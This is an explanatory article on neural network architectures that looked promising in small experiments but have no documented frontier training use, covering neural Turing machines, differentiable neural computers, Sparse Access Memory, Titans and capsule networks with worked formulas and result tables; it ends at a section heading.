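# Neural network architectures that worked at small scale but did not reach frontier training

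## What it means for an architecture to reach frontier training

A neural network's architecture specifies which operations the network applies, in what order, and which of them have trainable weights. Since 2014, researchers have published many architectures that matched or beat the standard ones in small experiments. Well-known examples include neural Turing machines, which add a memory that the network can read from and write to; capsule networks, which group the units of an image network into vectors; and Hyena, a language model design with very long filters. None of these became the standard design for the largest training runs, although developers later used parts of some rejected designs in very large models.

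### Parameters, compute and perplexity

A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every possible next token. Pretraining slightly adjusts the model's trainable weights, called parameters, to make the token that actually follows more probable, and repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens. Current models then go through reinforcement learning, in which they produce answers and training reinforces the ones that score well.

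Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), such as additions and multiplications, performed in a training run. A common estimate is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. For each token, the network uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition to make a prediction, then needs about four more operations per parameter to calculate how to adjust it. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training compute was about 3×10²³ FLOP.

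Researchers who propose an architecture usually train it alongside a baseline, the standard design at the time, and compare the results. For language models, they most often compare perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. A perplexity of 10 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. A design is "promising at small scale" if its authors report that it matched or beat the baseline in experiments far below frontier size.

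Lower perplexity is only part of what a developer wants. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss, from which perplexity is calculated, does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage. In Kaplan's published figures, as described by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower pretraining loss than its o3 model (0.876 against 0.902) but scored lower on Anthropic's composite index of capabilities (137 against 149). An architecture could therefore keep its advantage in perplexity at full size and still not give the better finished model.

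### Convolutional, recurrent and transformer networks

A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights, called a filter, at every position in its input. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the size of the input. Each output in a layer depends only on a small neighbourhood of that layer's input, so information from distant parts of an image combines only after several layers.

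A recurrent network processes a sequence one token at a time, and at each step it updates a fixed-length list of numbers called its state. The amount of computation also grows in proportion to the sequence's length. But everything the network retains from earlier text must fit in that state, and in the classic designs step 1,000 cannot begin until step 999 has finished. That wait wastes much of the capacity of chips built to do thousands of calculations at once.

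Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017. Each layer first mixes information between tokens through an operation called attention, then applies a small feed-forward network to each token separately. Because the transformer has no recurrence, each layer can process all positions of a text in parallel during training, which suits modern chips very well.

### Full attention and its cost

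For every token, an attention layer computes three vectors by multiplying the token's current representation with three trained matrices. These vectors are the query, the key and the value. Stacked up for a text of n tokens, they form the matrices Q, K and V, and the output of the layer is

softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

where d is the length of each query and key. The product QKᵀ is an n-by-n table that holds one score for each pair of a query and a key. Dividing by √d keeps the scores in a moderate range, because sums of d products tend to grow with √d. Softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to one. Multiplying by V then gives each token a weighted average of the values. In a language model the layer masks out the scores for later tokens, since those are what the model has to predict.

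In the four-token text "The cat sat down", "sat" might have scaled scores of 0 with "The", 2 with "cat" and 1 with itself. The exponentials of these scores are 1, 7.39 and 2.72, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each exponential by the sum gives weights of 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24, so the output for "sat" consists mostly of the value vector of "cat".

In full attention, a layer compares every token with itself and every earlier token, and computes a score for each pair. The first token needs one score, the second two, and so on, so a text of n tokens needs n(n+1)/2. That is 500,500 scores for a thousand tokens and about 500 billion, roughly a million times as many, for a million tokens. A transformer repeats the whole calculation in every layer, usually several times in parallel "heads". Efficient attention is any replacement for which the amount of computation grows more slowly with length.

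The computation such a replacement can save depends on the length of the text. In a transformer of the usual proportions and width w (the length of the vector that represents each token), the rest of a layer's work takes about 24w² operations per token for a prediction, however long the text is. For a text of n tokens, computing the scores and weighted averages adds about 2nw operations per token on average, if the program skips the masked scores. The two amounts are equal when n is 12w. With full attention throughout, a model of roughly GPT-3's dimensions, about 12,000 wide and working on texts of 2,000 tokens, would use between one and two percent as many operations on the quadratic part as on everything else, so there was little to gain at that length. At a million tokens, the quadratic part would take about seven times as many operations as the rest. Long texts also take a lot of memory,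 because a model that is generating text has to store the keys and values of all earlier tokens.

### Frontier runs and very large runs

The research institute Epoch AI keeps a public database of AI models. Its documentation, *Data on AI Models* (2025), defines a frontier model as one that was in the top ten by training compute when it came out. A frontier run is the training run that produced such a model.

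According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, based on the top five models rather than the top ten. Relative to the frontier, an experiment of fixed size therefore shrinks to a fifth of its size each year. Frontier runs were not always language models. Epoch AI found that the first models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP were DeepMind's Go programs AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero in 2017, and that language models reached that level two years later.

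In the data behind Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the first model over 10²⁶ FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025. The largest training run estimated in Epoch AI's summary of findings is that of Grok-3's successor, Grok 4, at about 5×10²⁶ FLOP, or some 5,000 times the 2017 mark. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips and cost $490 million. Larger runs may have followed without public compute figures.

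Because frontier training is so expensive, developers test their methods at a smaller scale first. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, who called these experiments essential before a long pretraining run: "You want to be sure that you've algorithmically got the right thing." The same article notes that evaluators did not find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5.

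Training compute has since become an even weaker guide to capability. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that pushed the frontier of capabilities, as 机器之心 reported. The forum commenter Vladimir Nesov noted in a reply in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) that this is consistent with higher figures for Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable. Still, Epoch AI had projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, and about ten even in its conservative scenario. If that is roughly right, some of the most capable models of 2026 were outside the top ten by training compute. Ranking by compute remains the better definition for judging architectures, because the open question about a promising design is whether it still works at very large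 scale.

A very large run, by contrast, trains a model with hundreds of billions of parameters or more, whatever its rank at the time. Such a run can use far less compute than a frontier run. MAI-Thinking-1, which Microsoft AI (2026) describes as competitive with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a wide range of benchmarks, has about a trillion parameters, but only 35 billion are active for any one token. This is because it is a mixture of experts, a design in which each layer contains many alternative blocks and sends each token through only a few of them. By the rule of thumb, pretraining it on 30 trillion tokens took about 6×10²⁴ FLOP, roughly an eightieth of the estimate for Grok 4 and a sixth of Epoch AI's estimate for the 2024 model GPT-4o. Later training stages add to the total, but hardly enough to close the gap.

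A design that works in a model of this kind has passed a serious test of scale but has not reached a frontier run. Much of the documented evidence comes from models at this level, including DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Kimi K3, two Chinese models that use alternatives to full attention.

### Three outcomes, and why "never" means "not yet"

Developers may use a published design in a frontier run unchanged, use it in altered form, or build one of its components into another architecture. A design that fits none of these cases has no documented use in a frontier run as of December 2026. The classification is often different for very large runs and needs to be stated separately for them.

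Whether an architecture was used as published or in altered form is partly a matter of judgment. The original transformer had an encoder for the sentence to be translated and a decoder that produced the translation. OpenAI's GPT models kept only the decoder, so on a strict reading even the transformer reached scale in altered form. It seems more sensible to ask whether the operation that the original paper presented as its main novelty keeps the same mathematical form. The attention formula does, so the transformer counts as used.

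A design that has not reached frontier training by December 2026 may still do so later. Researchers described mixtures of experts in 1991, and a report written twenty years later would have counted them as a failure. New chips, longer texts or a small repair to the method can all make an old design worth another try. One reliable technical report is enough to show that a frontier run used a design, but showing that none did would require the plans of every frontier model.

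### What developers disclose

Those plans are mostly secret. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, *Claude Debuts Another Opus* lists the parameter count, architecture, training data and methods as undisclosed. Outsiders often have to guess even the compute of closed models. Epoch AI inferred the figure for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro from its benchmark scores and marks its estimates for several OpenAI models as low-precision. Such lists also omit models that nobody has announced. For example, the charts that 机器之心 reproduced show three unreleased Anthropic models from August, September and November 2026, the last with a lower pretraining loss than any Claude model on the market.

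Outsiders can infer little about architecture from the same charts. Kaplan attributes much of the recent gain in capability to algorithmic progress, but a loss curve could fall because of better data, a better training procedure or a new kind of layer, and the curve alone does not show which. Outside inspection has not supplied this information. When the evaluation organisation METR examined how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the stated aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers", a description that would cover a superior architecture. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges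 that the world "can't see what's going on inside AI labs" and proposes that the public follow the share of research that AI performs, the oversight of AI agents and the allocation of compute, none of which would reveal an architecture.

Outsiders learn which architectures are in use mainly from published reports and from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Running a model requires its architecture as well as its parameters, so a developer who wants others to run the model has to make both public. This evidence is good for the models it covers, but a design with no documented use could already be running inside a closed model.

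The lag, the time from an architecture's first publication to its first frontier run, looks short in two familiar cases. Researchers at Microsoft published residual connections, shortcuts that carry a layer's input past the layer, in December 2015, and AlphaGo Zero's convolutional network used them less than two years later. The transformer dates from June 2017, and GPT-3 followed in under three years. Both cases are familiar because the architectures succeeded, so survivorship bias may make them a poor guide to whether the next promising design will reach a frontier run, or how soon.

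## 2014 to 2019: Neural Turing machines and differentiable memory

A recurrent network can retain only what fits in its state. In the long short-term memory network (LSTM), the standard design in the early 2010s, the number of parameters grows with the square of the state's size, so a larger state required much more computation. *Neural Turing Machines* (Graves, Wayne and Danihelka, 2014), from Google DeepMind, described a network with a separate memory that can grow without adding parameters. The name refers to the Turing machine, an idealised computer in which a simple control unit reads and writes symbols on a tape.

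The memory is a table of N slots, each holding a vector. The 2014 experiments used 128 slots of 20 numbers each. A controller, an ordinary neural network, receives the input and produces the output. At every time step it also outputs the settings for one or more heads. A read head returns a vector from the memory to the controller, and a write head changes the memory's contents.

A digital computer accesses one address at a time. Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which reduces the error through many small adjustments to the parameters. This fails with an all-or-nothing choice of address, because a tiny change in a parameter either leaves the address as it was or makes it jump. The neural Turing machine (NTM) therefore spreads each access over all the slots. Every head has a weighting, a list with one non-negative number per slot that adds up to one, and a well-trained network puts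 most of the weight on very few slots. The result varies smoothly with every parameter, which makes the memory "differentiable", so gradient descent can train the controller to choose where to read and write.

### One access, step by step

To find a slot by its content, the controller outputs a key vector k and a positive number β. The head compares the key with the content M(i) of every slot i:

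w₁(i) = exp(β·cos(k, M(i))) / Σⱼ exp(β·cos(k, M(j)))

Here cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The formula is a softmax, as in attention. A larger β puts more of the weight on the best match.

An interpolation gate g, between 0 and 1, mixes the result with the weighting that the head had at the previous time step:

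w₂ = g·w₁ + (1 − g)·w_previous

With g = 0, the head ignores the contents and carries on from where it was. The controller also outputs a distribution s over small moves, such as one slot back, none or one forward, and this shifts the weighting:

w₃(i) = Σⱼ w₂(j)·s(i − j)

The slots form a ring, so a move past the last one leads to the first. Shifting lets a head go through the slots in order, whatever they contain. It also smears the weighting over neighbouring slots unless s is perfectly sharp, so the last stage sharpens it again with a number γ of at least 1:

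w(i) = w₃(i)^γ / Σⱼ w₃(j)^γ

A read head then returns the weighted average r = Σᵢ w(i)·M(i). A write head first erases and then adds, using two vectors e and a from the controller:

M(i) ← M(i)·(1 − w(i)·e) + w(i)·a

where the products of vectors go element by element.

Suppose a memory has three slots that contain (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and the head was last on slot 3. The controller outputs the key (1, 0) with β = 2, g = 0.9 and γ = 3. It assigns a weight of 0.9 to moving one slot forward and 0.1 to not moving.

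| Stage | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content match | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| Interpolation | 0.780 | 0.106 | 0.114 |
| Shift | 0.181 | 0.713 | 0.106 |
| Sharpening | 0.016 | 0.981 | 0.003 |

The key matches slot 1, and the shift moves the focus to slot 2. A read returns (0.013, 0.981), which is close to the content of slot 2. If a write head uses the same weighting, with e = (1, 1) and a = (0.5, 0.5), slot 2 becomes (0.490, 0.510). Slot 1 also changes slightly, from (1, 0) to (0.992, 0.008), because a blurred write changes every slot.

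### Copying, recall and sorting

Graves and colleagues compared NTMs with LSTMs on small algorithmic tasks. In the copy task, the network had to reproduce a sequence of random eight-bit vectors from memory, and it trained on sequences of 1 to 20 vectors. The NTM then copied sequences of up to 50 with very few mistakes. In a sequence of 120 it duplicated one vector, which pushed all the later ones back a place. The LSTM was almost perfect up to length 20 but broke down beyond it, although it had 1.35 million parameters against 17,162 for the smaller of two NTMs. The NTM's weightings showed that it did better because it wrote each vector to the next slot, then returned to the start and read the slots in the same order, much as a programmer would.

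In the associative recall task, the network saw a list of items, each made of three six-bit vectors, then saw one of the items again and had to output the one that followed it in the list. The NTM got close to zero error within about 30,000 training sequences, while the LSTM had not done so after a million. Training lists had two to six items, but the best NTM was nearly perfect on lists of 12 and averaged less than one bit of error on lists of 15. It combined the two kinds of addressing, as in the example above, by finding the matching content and then shifting by one.

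In the sorting task, the network received 20 vectors with priorities and had to output the 16 with the highest priorities, in order. NTMs reached a much lower error than the LSTM, but the published curves cover only this one length, so they do not show whether the network had learned to sort lists in general. An NTM that had learned to repeat a sequence up to ten times could continue past ten, but it lost count and did not stop at the right point. NTMs were only slightly better than the LSTM at estimating probabilities from a stream of bits.

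Some of the errors came from the particular training run. Aleš (2018), in *Neural Turing Machines: Convergence of Copy Tasks*, trained the original design again and tested it on 10,000 sequences of length 120. Only 36 outputs had an error, each a single wrong bit. Repetition remained difficult. When the network had to repeat ten vectors 20 times, twice as many times as in training, 4,418 of 10,000 outputs contained errors.

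The NTM was promising at small scale, but a few lines of ordinary code can solve the tasks it was tested on. The tasks were useful because they showed that a network could learn such procedures from examples.

### The differentiable neural computer

The same group published a successor in *Nature* two years later. *Hybrid computing using a neural network with dynamic external memory* (Graves, Wayne and colleagues, 2016) listed three defects of the NTM. The network had no way to keep one block of stored data from overwriting another, could not free slots it no longer needed, and lost track of the order of its writes whenever a head jumped to a distant slot.

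Their differentiable neural computer (DNC) replaces the shifts with usage values and a link matrix. Each slot has a usage value between 0 and 1, which rises when a head writes there and which the controller can lower after a read. The write head can use these values to find unused slots anywhere in memory. The N-by-N link matrix L records the order of writes. Its entry L[i, j] is close to 1 if slot i was written right after slot j. Multiplying a weighting by L moves it to the slots written next, and multiplying by the transpose of L moves it back. Since none of this depends on the size of the memory, users can enlarge a trained DNC's memory without retraining it.

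For the graph tasks, the DNC read a list of connections, such as "Oxford Circus, Tottenham Court Road, Central line", and answered questions about them. It trained on random graphs and was then tested on part of the London Underground map, with 84 connections. It followed seven-step routes correctly 98.8% of the time but found the shortest path between stations four steps apart only 55.3% of the time. On an invented family tree, it identified four-step relations with 81.8% accuracy. *Differentiable neural computers* (Wayne and Graves, 2016) gives the example "Who is Freya's maternal great uncle?", which the network had to answer from statements about parents, children and siblings. The best LSTM found in an extensive search averaged 37% accuracy on the first and easiest lesson of the route-following task, after almost two million training examples.

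The DNC also learned to solve a block puzzle through reinforcement learning. It stored several goals in memory and then carried out whichever one it was asked for. A simple classifier predicted the first move with 89% accuracy from the memory's contents just after the chosen goal was written, compared with 17% from the frequency of moves alone. This is good evidence that the network used its memory for planning.

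The question-answering test was bAbI, a set of 20 types of question about very short artificial stories. The best DNC had an average error of 3.8%. A memory network had the previous best result for one model trained on all the types together, 7.5%. Memory networks, which Facebook researchers introduced in the same month as the NTM, load a text into memory once and then query it several times by content. They do not learn to write to memory, so they cannot revise what they have stored.

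None of the DNC's tasks needed more than 512 memory slots, and Graves and colleagues wrote that real-world data would require thousands or millions. Every task except bAbI also needed a curriculum, a training schedule that moves gradually from easy problems to harder ones, but natural text does not come sorted by difficulty.

### Why the memory was hard to scale

An NTM or DNC compares its key with every slot at every time step, and a write can change every slot. Computation therefore grows with the number of slots times the number of steps. Storage during training grows the same way, because a straightforward program keeps a copy of the whole memory from each step to calculate gradients. In *Scaling Memory-Augmented Neural Networks with Sparse Reads and Writes*, Rae, Hunt and colleagues (2016) found that training an NTM over 100 steps took about 30 megabytes with 64 slots and 29 gigabytes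 with 64,000. The DNC's link matrix grows with the square of the number of slots, so a million slots would need a trillion entries, though Graves and colleagues had an approximation that avoided most of them.

The steps also have to run one after another, because the controller's input at each step includes what a head read at the previous one. A text of 2,000 tokens therefore takes a chain of 2,000 steps. The signal that adjusts the parameters has to travel back along the same chain, and Aleš says this depth is why NTMs are hard to train. In GPT-3, the chain is 96 layers long regardless of the text's length.

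Training was also unreliable. Collier and Beel (2018), in *Implementing Neural Turing Machines*, examined seven open-source versions of the NTM, since DeepMind had not released its code. Users of three of them reported that gradients sometimes became NaN, which ended the training run. Collier and Beel suspected the initial contents of the memory, which the original paper had not specified. Five of the seven versions filled the memory with random numbers, and the network then failed to learn the copy task in the time allowed. With every entry set to 0.000001, it learned all three tasks they tried, and learned copying four to five times faster than an LSTM.

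A missing detail thus explains some of the NTM's bad reputation. It may not explain all of it, because Collier and Beel used the same 128 slots as the original, and the design is meant to have a large memory. Zhang, Yu and Zhou (2015) at IBM had found in *Structured Memory for Neural Turing Machines* that NTMs with a small memory usually trained well, while those with a large memory struggled and their test error sometimes jumped.

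### Sparse Access Memory

Rae and colleagues, also at DeepMind, designed Sparse Access Memory (SAM) to avoid reading and writing every slot at each step. SAM reads only the few slots that best match the key, typically four or eight. It finds approximate matches with an index similar to those in search engines, in a time that grows with the logarithm of the number of slots. It writes either to the slots it just read or to the one that has gone unused for longest. Because each step changes only a few slots, the program can store the changes instead of copying the whole memory, and undo them one by one when it calculates the adjustments to the network's weights.

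In tests by Rae and colleagues, a forward and backward pass with a million memory slots took 12 seconds for the NTM and 7 milliseconds for SAM. With 64,000 slots, the NTM needed 29 gigabytes of memory for 100 steps, and SAM needed 7.8 megabytes. SAM also learned about as well as the dense versions, and sometimes faster. After training on associative recall with sequences of up to 10,000 steps, it performed far better than chance on sequences of 200,000.

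They also repeated the bAbI test with 15 training runs for each design, including a sparse version of the DNC:

| Design | Error of the best run | Mean error of 15 runs |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 28.0% | 28.7% |
| NTM | 17.5% | 26.6% |
| DNC | 5.2% | 12.8% |
| SAM | 4.1% | 11.5% |
| Sparse DNC | 2.9% | 6.4% |

On average, the NTM was hardly better than an LSTM on this task, even though it had clearly outperformed the LSTM at copying. For the other memory designs, the mean error was more than twice that of the best run. A laboratory can run a small experiment 15 times and keep the best result, but it cannot repeat a frontier training run that way.

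SAM removed the most obvious obstacle, but no large model followed. This is most likely because SAM reduced the computation in each step but still had to run the steps in sequence, since its LSTM controller needed the result of the previous read. Hardware probably mattered too. The speed comparison ran on a desktop computer's processor, whereas large training runs use chips that are best at multiplying big, dense matrices and gain much less from looking up a few scattered entries.

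There was also little evidence that a large memory would improve a language model. Rae and colleagues mention language modelling and translation as promising uses, but they tested their model on algorithmic tasks, on bAbI, which has a vocabulary of about 150 words, and on recognizing handwritten characters from a few examples. Some later work used the same kind of test. *A brain-inspired memory transformation based differentiable neural computer for reasoning-based question answering*, for example, refines the DNC's addressing and allocation and reports better accuracy on bAbI.

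Finally, SAM solved a problem that the largest models did not yet have. The transformer appeared the following year, and full attention still took little compute at the text length GPT-3 worked with, so a memory with a million slots had little to offer. These reasons are inferences from computing requirements and timing, as there is no documented attempt to train SAM at large scale. The idea of a huge table with few entries in use at a time returned in product-key memory in 2019 and in DeepSeek's Engram, but those tables do not change while the model is running.

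### What the transformer kept and what it dropped

A transformer reads from its context much like an NTM looks up memory slots by content. The transformer compares vectors using a scaled dot product instead of cosine similarity, and it stores a separate key and value for each token, whereas an NTM slot serves as both.

The transformer and the NTM write to memory differently. *Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025) describes the transformer as a model with a growing memory, to which each token appends its key and value without compression. The transformer has no erase vector, does not select where to write, and never revises an entry. This also lets it train in parallel, because the keys and values in a layer depend only on the output of the layer below. An NTM has to run step by step, because what the controller writes depends on what it has just read, which depends on earlier writes.

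The drawback is that the memory grows with the text, while an NTM's memory stays the same size. Neither design keeps anything in memory from one text to the next. Graves and colleagues reset the NTM's memory at the start of every sequence.

The NTM, the DNC and SAM have no documented use in a frontier training run. Every transformer uses soft content-based reading, but it would be generous to count this as a surviving part of the NTM, because Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio had published a form of it for machine translation a month earlier. "Neural Turing Machines" cites their work as a precursor. The transformer left out the parts that were new in the NTM, which were learned writing and movement between slots.

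### Writable memory since 2024

Interest in learned writing revived once models began to handle very long texts. In Titans, from Google Research, the long-term memory is itself a small neural network, and the model stores information by changing that network's parameters while it reads. Each token supplies a key k and a value v, and a loss ℓ measures how badly the memory network ℳ predicts the value from the key. Behrouz and colleagues call the gradient of this loss, written ∇ℓ, the "surprise", and they update the memory as follows:

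Sₜ = ηₜ·Sₜ₋₁ − θₜ·∇ℓ(ℳₜ₋₁; xₜ)

ℳₜ = ℳₜ₋₁ + Sₜ

An unexpected token xₜ changes the memory much more than a predictable one does. The term with ηₜ carries over some surprise from earlier tokens, so the memory also records what follows a surprising event. The model computes ηₜ and θₜ from the current token. Another factor shrinks the old contents, which lets the model forget.

The connection with the NTM is easiest to see if the memory is a single matrix ℳ and the loss is ½‖ℳk − v‖². For a key of length one, a full gradient step without carried-over surprise gives

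ℳ ← ℳ − (ℳk)kᵀ + vkᵀ

The first change removes the value stored under the key and the second adds the new one, so this is again an erase followed by an add. This update was called the delta rule long before the NTM. Linear-attention layers that apply the rule to a matrix have reached much larger sizes than Titans, whose memory can have several layers.

Titans also addresses the problem of sequential steps by processing tokens in chunks, so that most of the work becomes matrix multiplication. It keeps ordinary attention over a limited window for recent text. Behrouz and colleagues report that it outperformed transformers with the same window and came close to those that attend to the whole text. It could also find a fact hidden in more than two million tokens of filler. Their language models had fewer than a billion parameters, hundreds of times fewer than very large models have.

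Later related designs include Nested Learning, which updates different parts of a model at different speeds, and TTT-E2E and In-Place TTT, which continue to train some of a model's own parameters as it reads. *Memory for Large Language Models* (Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists all three and gives the main risks of such methods as drift, instability and a mismatch between what the memory optimises and what the model needs. None of these designs has a documented use in a frontier run as of December 2026.

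Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025) tested Titans independently in *Titans Revisited*. They had to build their own version because Google had released no code and had left out details such as the number of layers and attention heads. On a task of filling in missing words in news articles, their version reached 5.51% accuracy and a standard transformer reached 5.58%. Without the neural memory, their version's accuracy fell to 5.23%. The memory helped much more in film recommendation, where their version scored 0.437 on a measure of ranking quality and attention alone scored 0.342. The standard transformer still did slightly better, at 0.445. The models were small and read their input in short chunks, often of only 32 tokens, so the results are weak evidence of how Titans performs at the lengths it was designed for.

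Di Nepi and colleagues also tested whether the memory could learn by itself after training, by freezing the rest of the network and running 50 more passes through the data. The scores changed only in the fourth decimal place, and slowly got worse with further passes. One explanation they suggest is that the frozen layers kept producing keys and values suited to the old memory as the memory changed.

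## 2017 to 2026: Capsule networks and the argument about hardware

Capsule networks were meant to replace the convolutional network, the standard design for images in the 2010s. Each unit of a convolutional network outputs a single number for how strongly some feature, such as an edge or an eye, is present at some position. Many of these networks also use max-pooling, which keeps the largest number in each small neighbourhood and discards its exact position. This makes the network tolerant of small shifts but loses information about how parts fit together. Convolutional networks also have no built-in way to handle rotation, stretching or a new viewpoint. They have to learn these from examples, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of properties that can vary, such as angle, size and skew.

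*Dynamic Routing Between Capsules* (Sabour, Frosst and Hinton, 2017) proposed grouping a network's units into capsules, each of which outputs a vector. The vector's length represents the probability that a particular object or part is present, and its direction represents pose (position, size and orientation) and other properties. A matrix describes how a part relates to a whole. When a face turns, the poses of the nose and the face change together, but the matrix relating them stays the same. A network that has learned this matrix should therefore recognise the face from angles missing from its training data.

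Hinton published a capsule system in 2011, but its users had to supply the transformation matrices. The 2017 network learned them, and it also had a procedure for deciding, separately for each image, which parts belong to which whole. Sabour and colleagues compared the intended result to a parse tree, a diagram that shows how words combine into phrases and phrases into a sentence.

### Routing by agreement

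Let u(i) be the output of capsule i in one layer. For each capsule j in the layer above, the network multiplies u(i) by a trained matrix:

û(i, j) = W(i, j)·u(i)

The result is a vote, a prediction of the pose of whole j from the pose of part i. The network then decides how much of each part's output goes to each possible parent. These shares are the coupling coefficients c, which come from a softmax over scores b that start at zero:

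c(i, j) = exp(b(i, j)) / Σₖ exp(b(i, k))

Each parent adds up its votes, weighted by the coupling coefficients, and a "squashing" function shrinks the sum to a length below 1 without changing its direction:

s(j) = Σᵢ c(i, j)·û(i, j)

v(j) = ‖s(j)‖² / (1 + ‖s(j)‖²) · s(j)/‖s(j)‖

Here ‖s(j)‖ is the length of s(j). Finally, the network compares each vote with the parent's output through a dot product and adds the result to the score:

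b(i, j) ← b(i, j) + û(i, j)·v(j)

The procedure then repeats with the new scores. On the next pass, a part whose vote agrees with the other votes for a parent sends more of its output to that parent and less to the other parents.

Suppose two parts each vote for two possible parents, A and B. All four votes have the same length, but only the votes for A agree.

| Step | Parent A | Parent B |
|---|---|---|
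| Vote of part 1 | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Vote of part 2 | (2, 1) | (−2, 1) |
| Coupling, first pass | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Weighted sum s | (2, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Length of output v | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Dot product with each vote | 1.86 | 0.50 |
| Coupling, second pass | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Length of output v | 0.93 | 0.14 |

After two passes, the network assigns a fairly high probability to A being present and a fairly low one to B. Sabour and colleagues recommended three passes. With only one pass, all couplings stay equal, so a one-pass network is a useful control for testing whether the routing helps.

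The softmax in a capsule network divides each part's output among the wholes it might belong to. This is the reverse of attention, where the softmax divides each receiving token's weight among the tokens it reads from.

### Results on digits and toys

The first network, CapsNet, was small. An ordinary convolutional layer fed 1,152 capsules of eight numbers each, and these voted for ten capsules of 16 numbers, one for each digit. The training loss for digit k was

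L(k) = T·max(0, 0.9 − ‖v(k)‖)² + 0.5·(1 − T)·max(0, ‖v(k)‖ − 0.1)²

where T is 1 if the digit is in the image and 0 otherwise. The loss pushes the right capsule's length above 0.9 and all others below 0.1. A second loss made a small decoder network redraw the image from the right capsule's vector. When Sabour and colleagues changed single numbers in that vector, the redrawn digit became wider, thicker or more slanted, so the vectors did describe properties of the digit.

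They tested CapsNet on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and on MultiMNIST, in which they laid pairs of digits on top of each other:

| Network | Routing passes | Redrawing loss | MNIST error | MultiMNIST error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional baseline | – | – | 0.39% | 8.1% |
| CapsNet | 1 | no | 0.34% | – |
| CapsNet | 3 | no | 0.35% | – |
| CapsNet | 1 | yes | 0.29% | 7.5% |
| CapsNet | 3 | yes | 0.25% | 5.2% |

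On MNIST, the best CapsNet misclassified only 14 fewer images out of 10,000 than the baseline, and routing made no difference without the redrawing loss. However, CapsNet used far fewer parameters, 8.2 million against 35.4 million. Overlapping digits provide better evidence for routing, since two extra passes cut the error by almost a third. Routing also seems best suited to that task, because the network has to decide which strokes belong to which digit.

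Sabour and colleagues tested how well CapsNet recognized digits in poses it had not seen in training. They trained CapsNet and a convolutional network on digits that had been shifted but not otherwise altered, and stopped when both were about 99.2% accurate on ordinary digits. They then tested both networks on affNIST, whose digits are also slightly rotated, sheared and resized. CapsNet scored 79% and the convolutional network 66%.

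The third kind of test used pictures of objects. SmallNORB contains grey images of toy animals, people, cars, trucks and planes, photographed from many angles against a plain background. CapsNet had an error of 2.7%, about as good as the best published result. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, a combination of seven CapsNets had an error of 10.6%, about the same as the first convolutional networks tried on the dataset several years earlier. Sabour and colleagues blamed the varied backgrounds, because a capsule network tends to account for everything in an image, and one of reasonable size cannot model all the clutter in a photograph.

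CapsNet was promising at small scale, but only on simple images. Its developers compared capsule research to research on recurrent networks for speech recognition around 2000, and expected capsules to need "a lot more small insights" to outperform a highly developed technology.

### Matrix capsules

The same three researchers soon revised the design in *Matrix Capsules with EM Routing* (Hinton, Sabour and Frosst, 2018). Each capsule now had a four-by-four matrix for the pose and a separate number for the probability that the object is present, which made squashing unnecessary. The change also reduced the number of parameters, because transforming a four-by-four pose takes a four-by-four matrix with 16 entries, while transforming one vector of 16 numbers into another takes a matrix with 256.

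The new routing procedure looks for clusters of votes. It is a version of expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard statistical method that alternates between assigning data points to clusters and recalculating each cluster's centre and spread. The activation of a parent j is

a(j) = logistic(λ·(βₐ − Σₕ (βᵤ + log σₕ)·Σᵢ r(i, j)))

where r(i, j) is the share of part i assigned to the parent, σₕ is the spread of the votes along dimension h, and the logistic function turns any number into a probability. The network learns βₐ and βᵤ, and λ follows a fixed schedule. Votes that lie close together have a small σₕ, which raises the activation.

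On smallNORB, this network had an error rate of 1.8%, or 1.4% when it averaged its answers over several crops of each image. The best earlier result was 2.56%. Hinton and colleagues' convolutional baseline had an error rate of 5.2% with 4.2 million parameters, compared with 310,000 for the capsule network. They trained both networks on a limited range of camera angles, stopped when each had an error rate of 3.7% on those angles, and tested them on angles outside that range. The convolutional network's error rate rose to 20% and the capsule network's to 13.5%.

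The network's accuracy depended heavily on routing. Its error on smallNORB was 9.7% with one routing pass, 2.2% with two, 1.8% with three and 3.9% with five. On CIFAR-10 the error was 11.9%, so the new design still had trouble with natural photographs. Hinton and colleagues called smallNORB ideal for developing shape recognition because it lacks many features of real images. They planned an efficient version of the network for ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in a thousand classes.

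Other researchers kept improving the results on smallNORB, a dataset of images of toys. In *An Algorithm for Routing Capsules in All Domains* (2019), Heinsen reached 99.1% accuracy with fewer parameters and about a tenth of the training that earlier capsule models needed, and also applied the same algorithm to language.

### Does the routing help?

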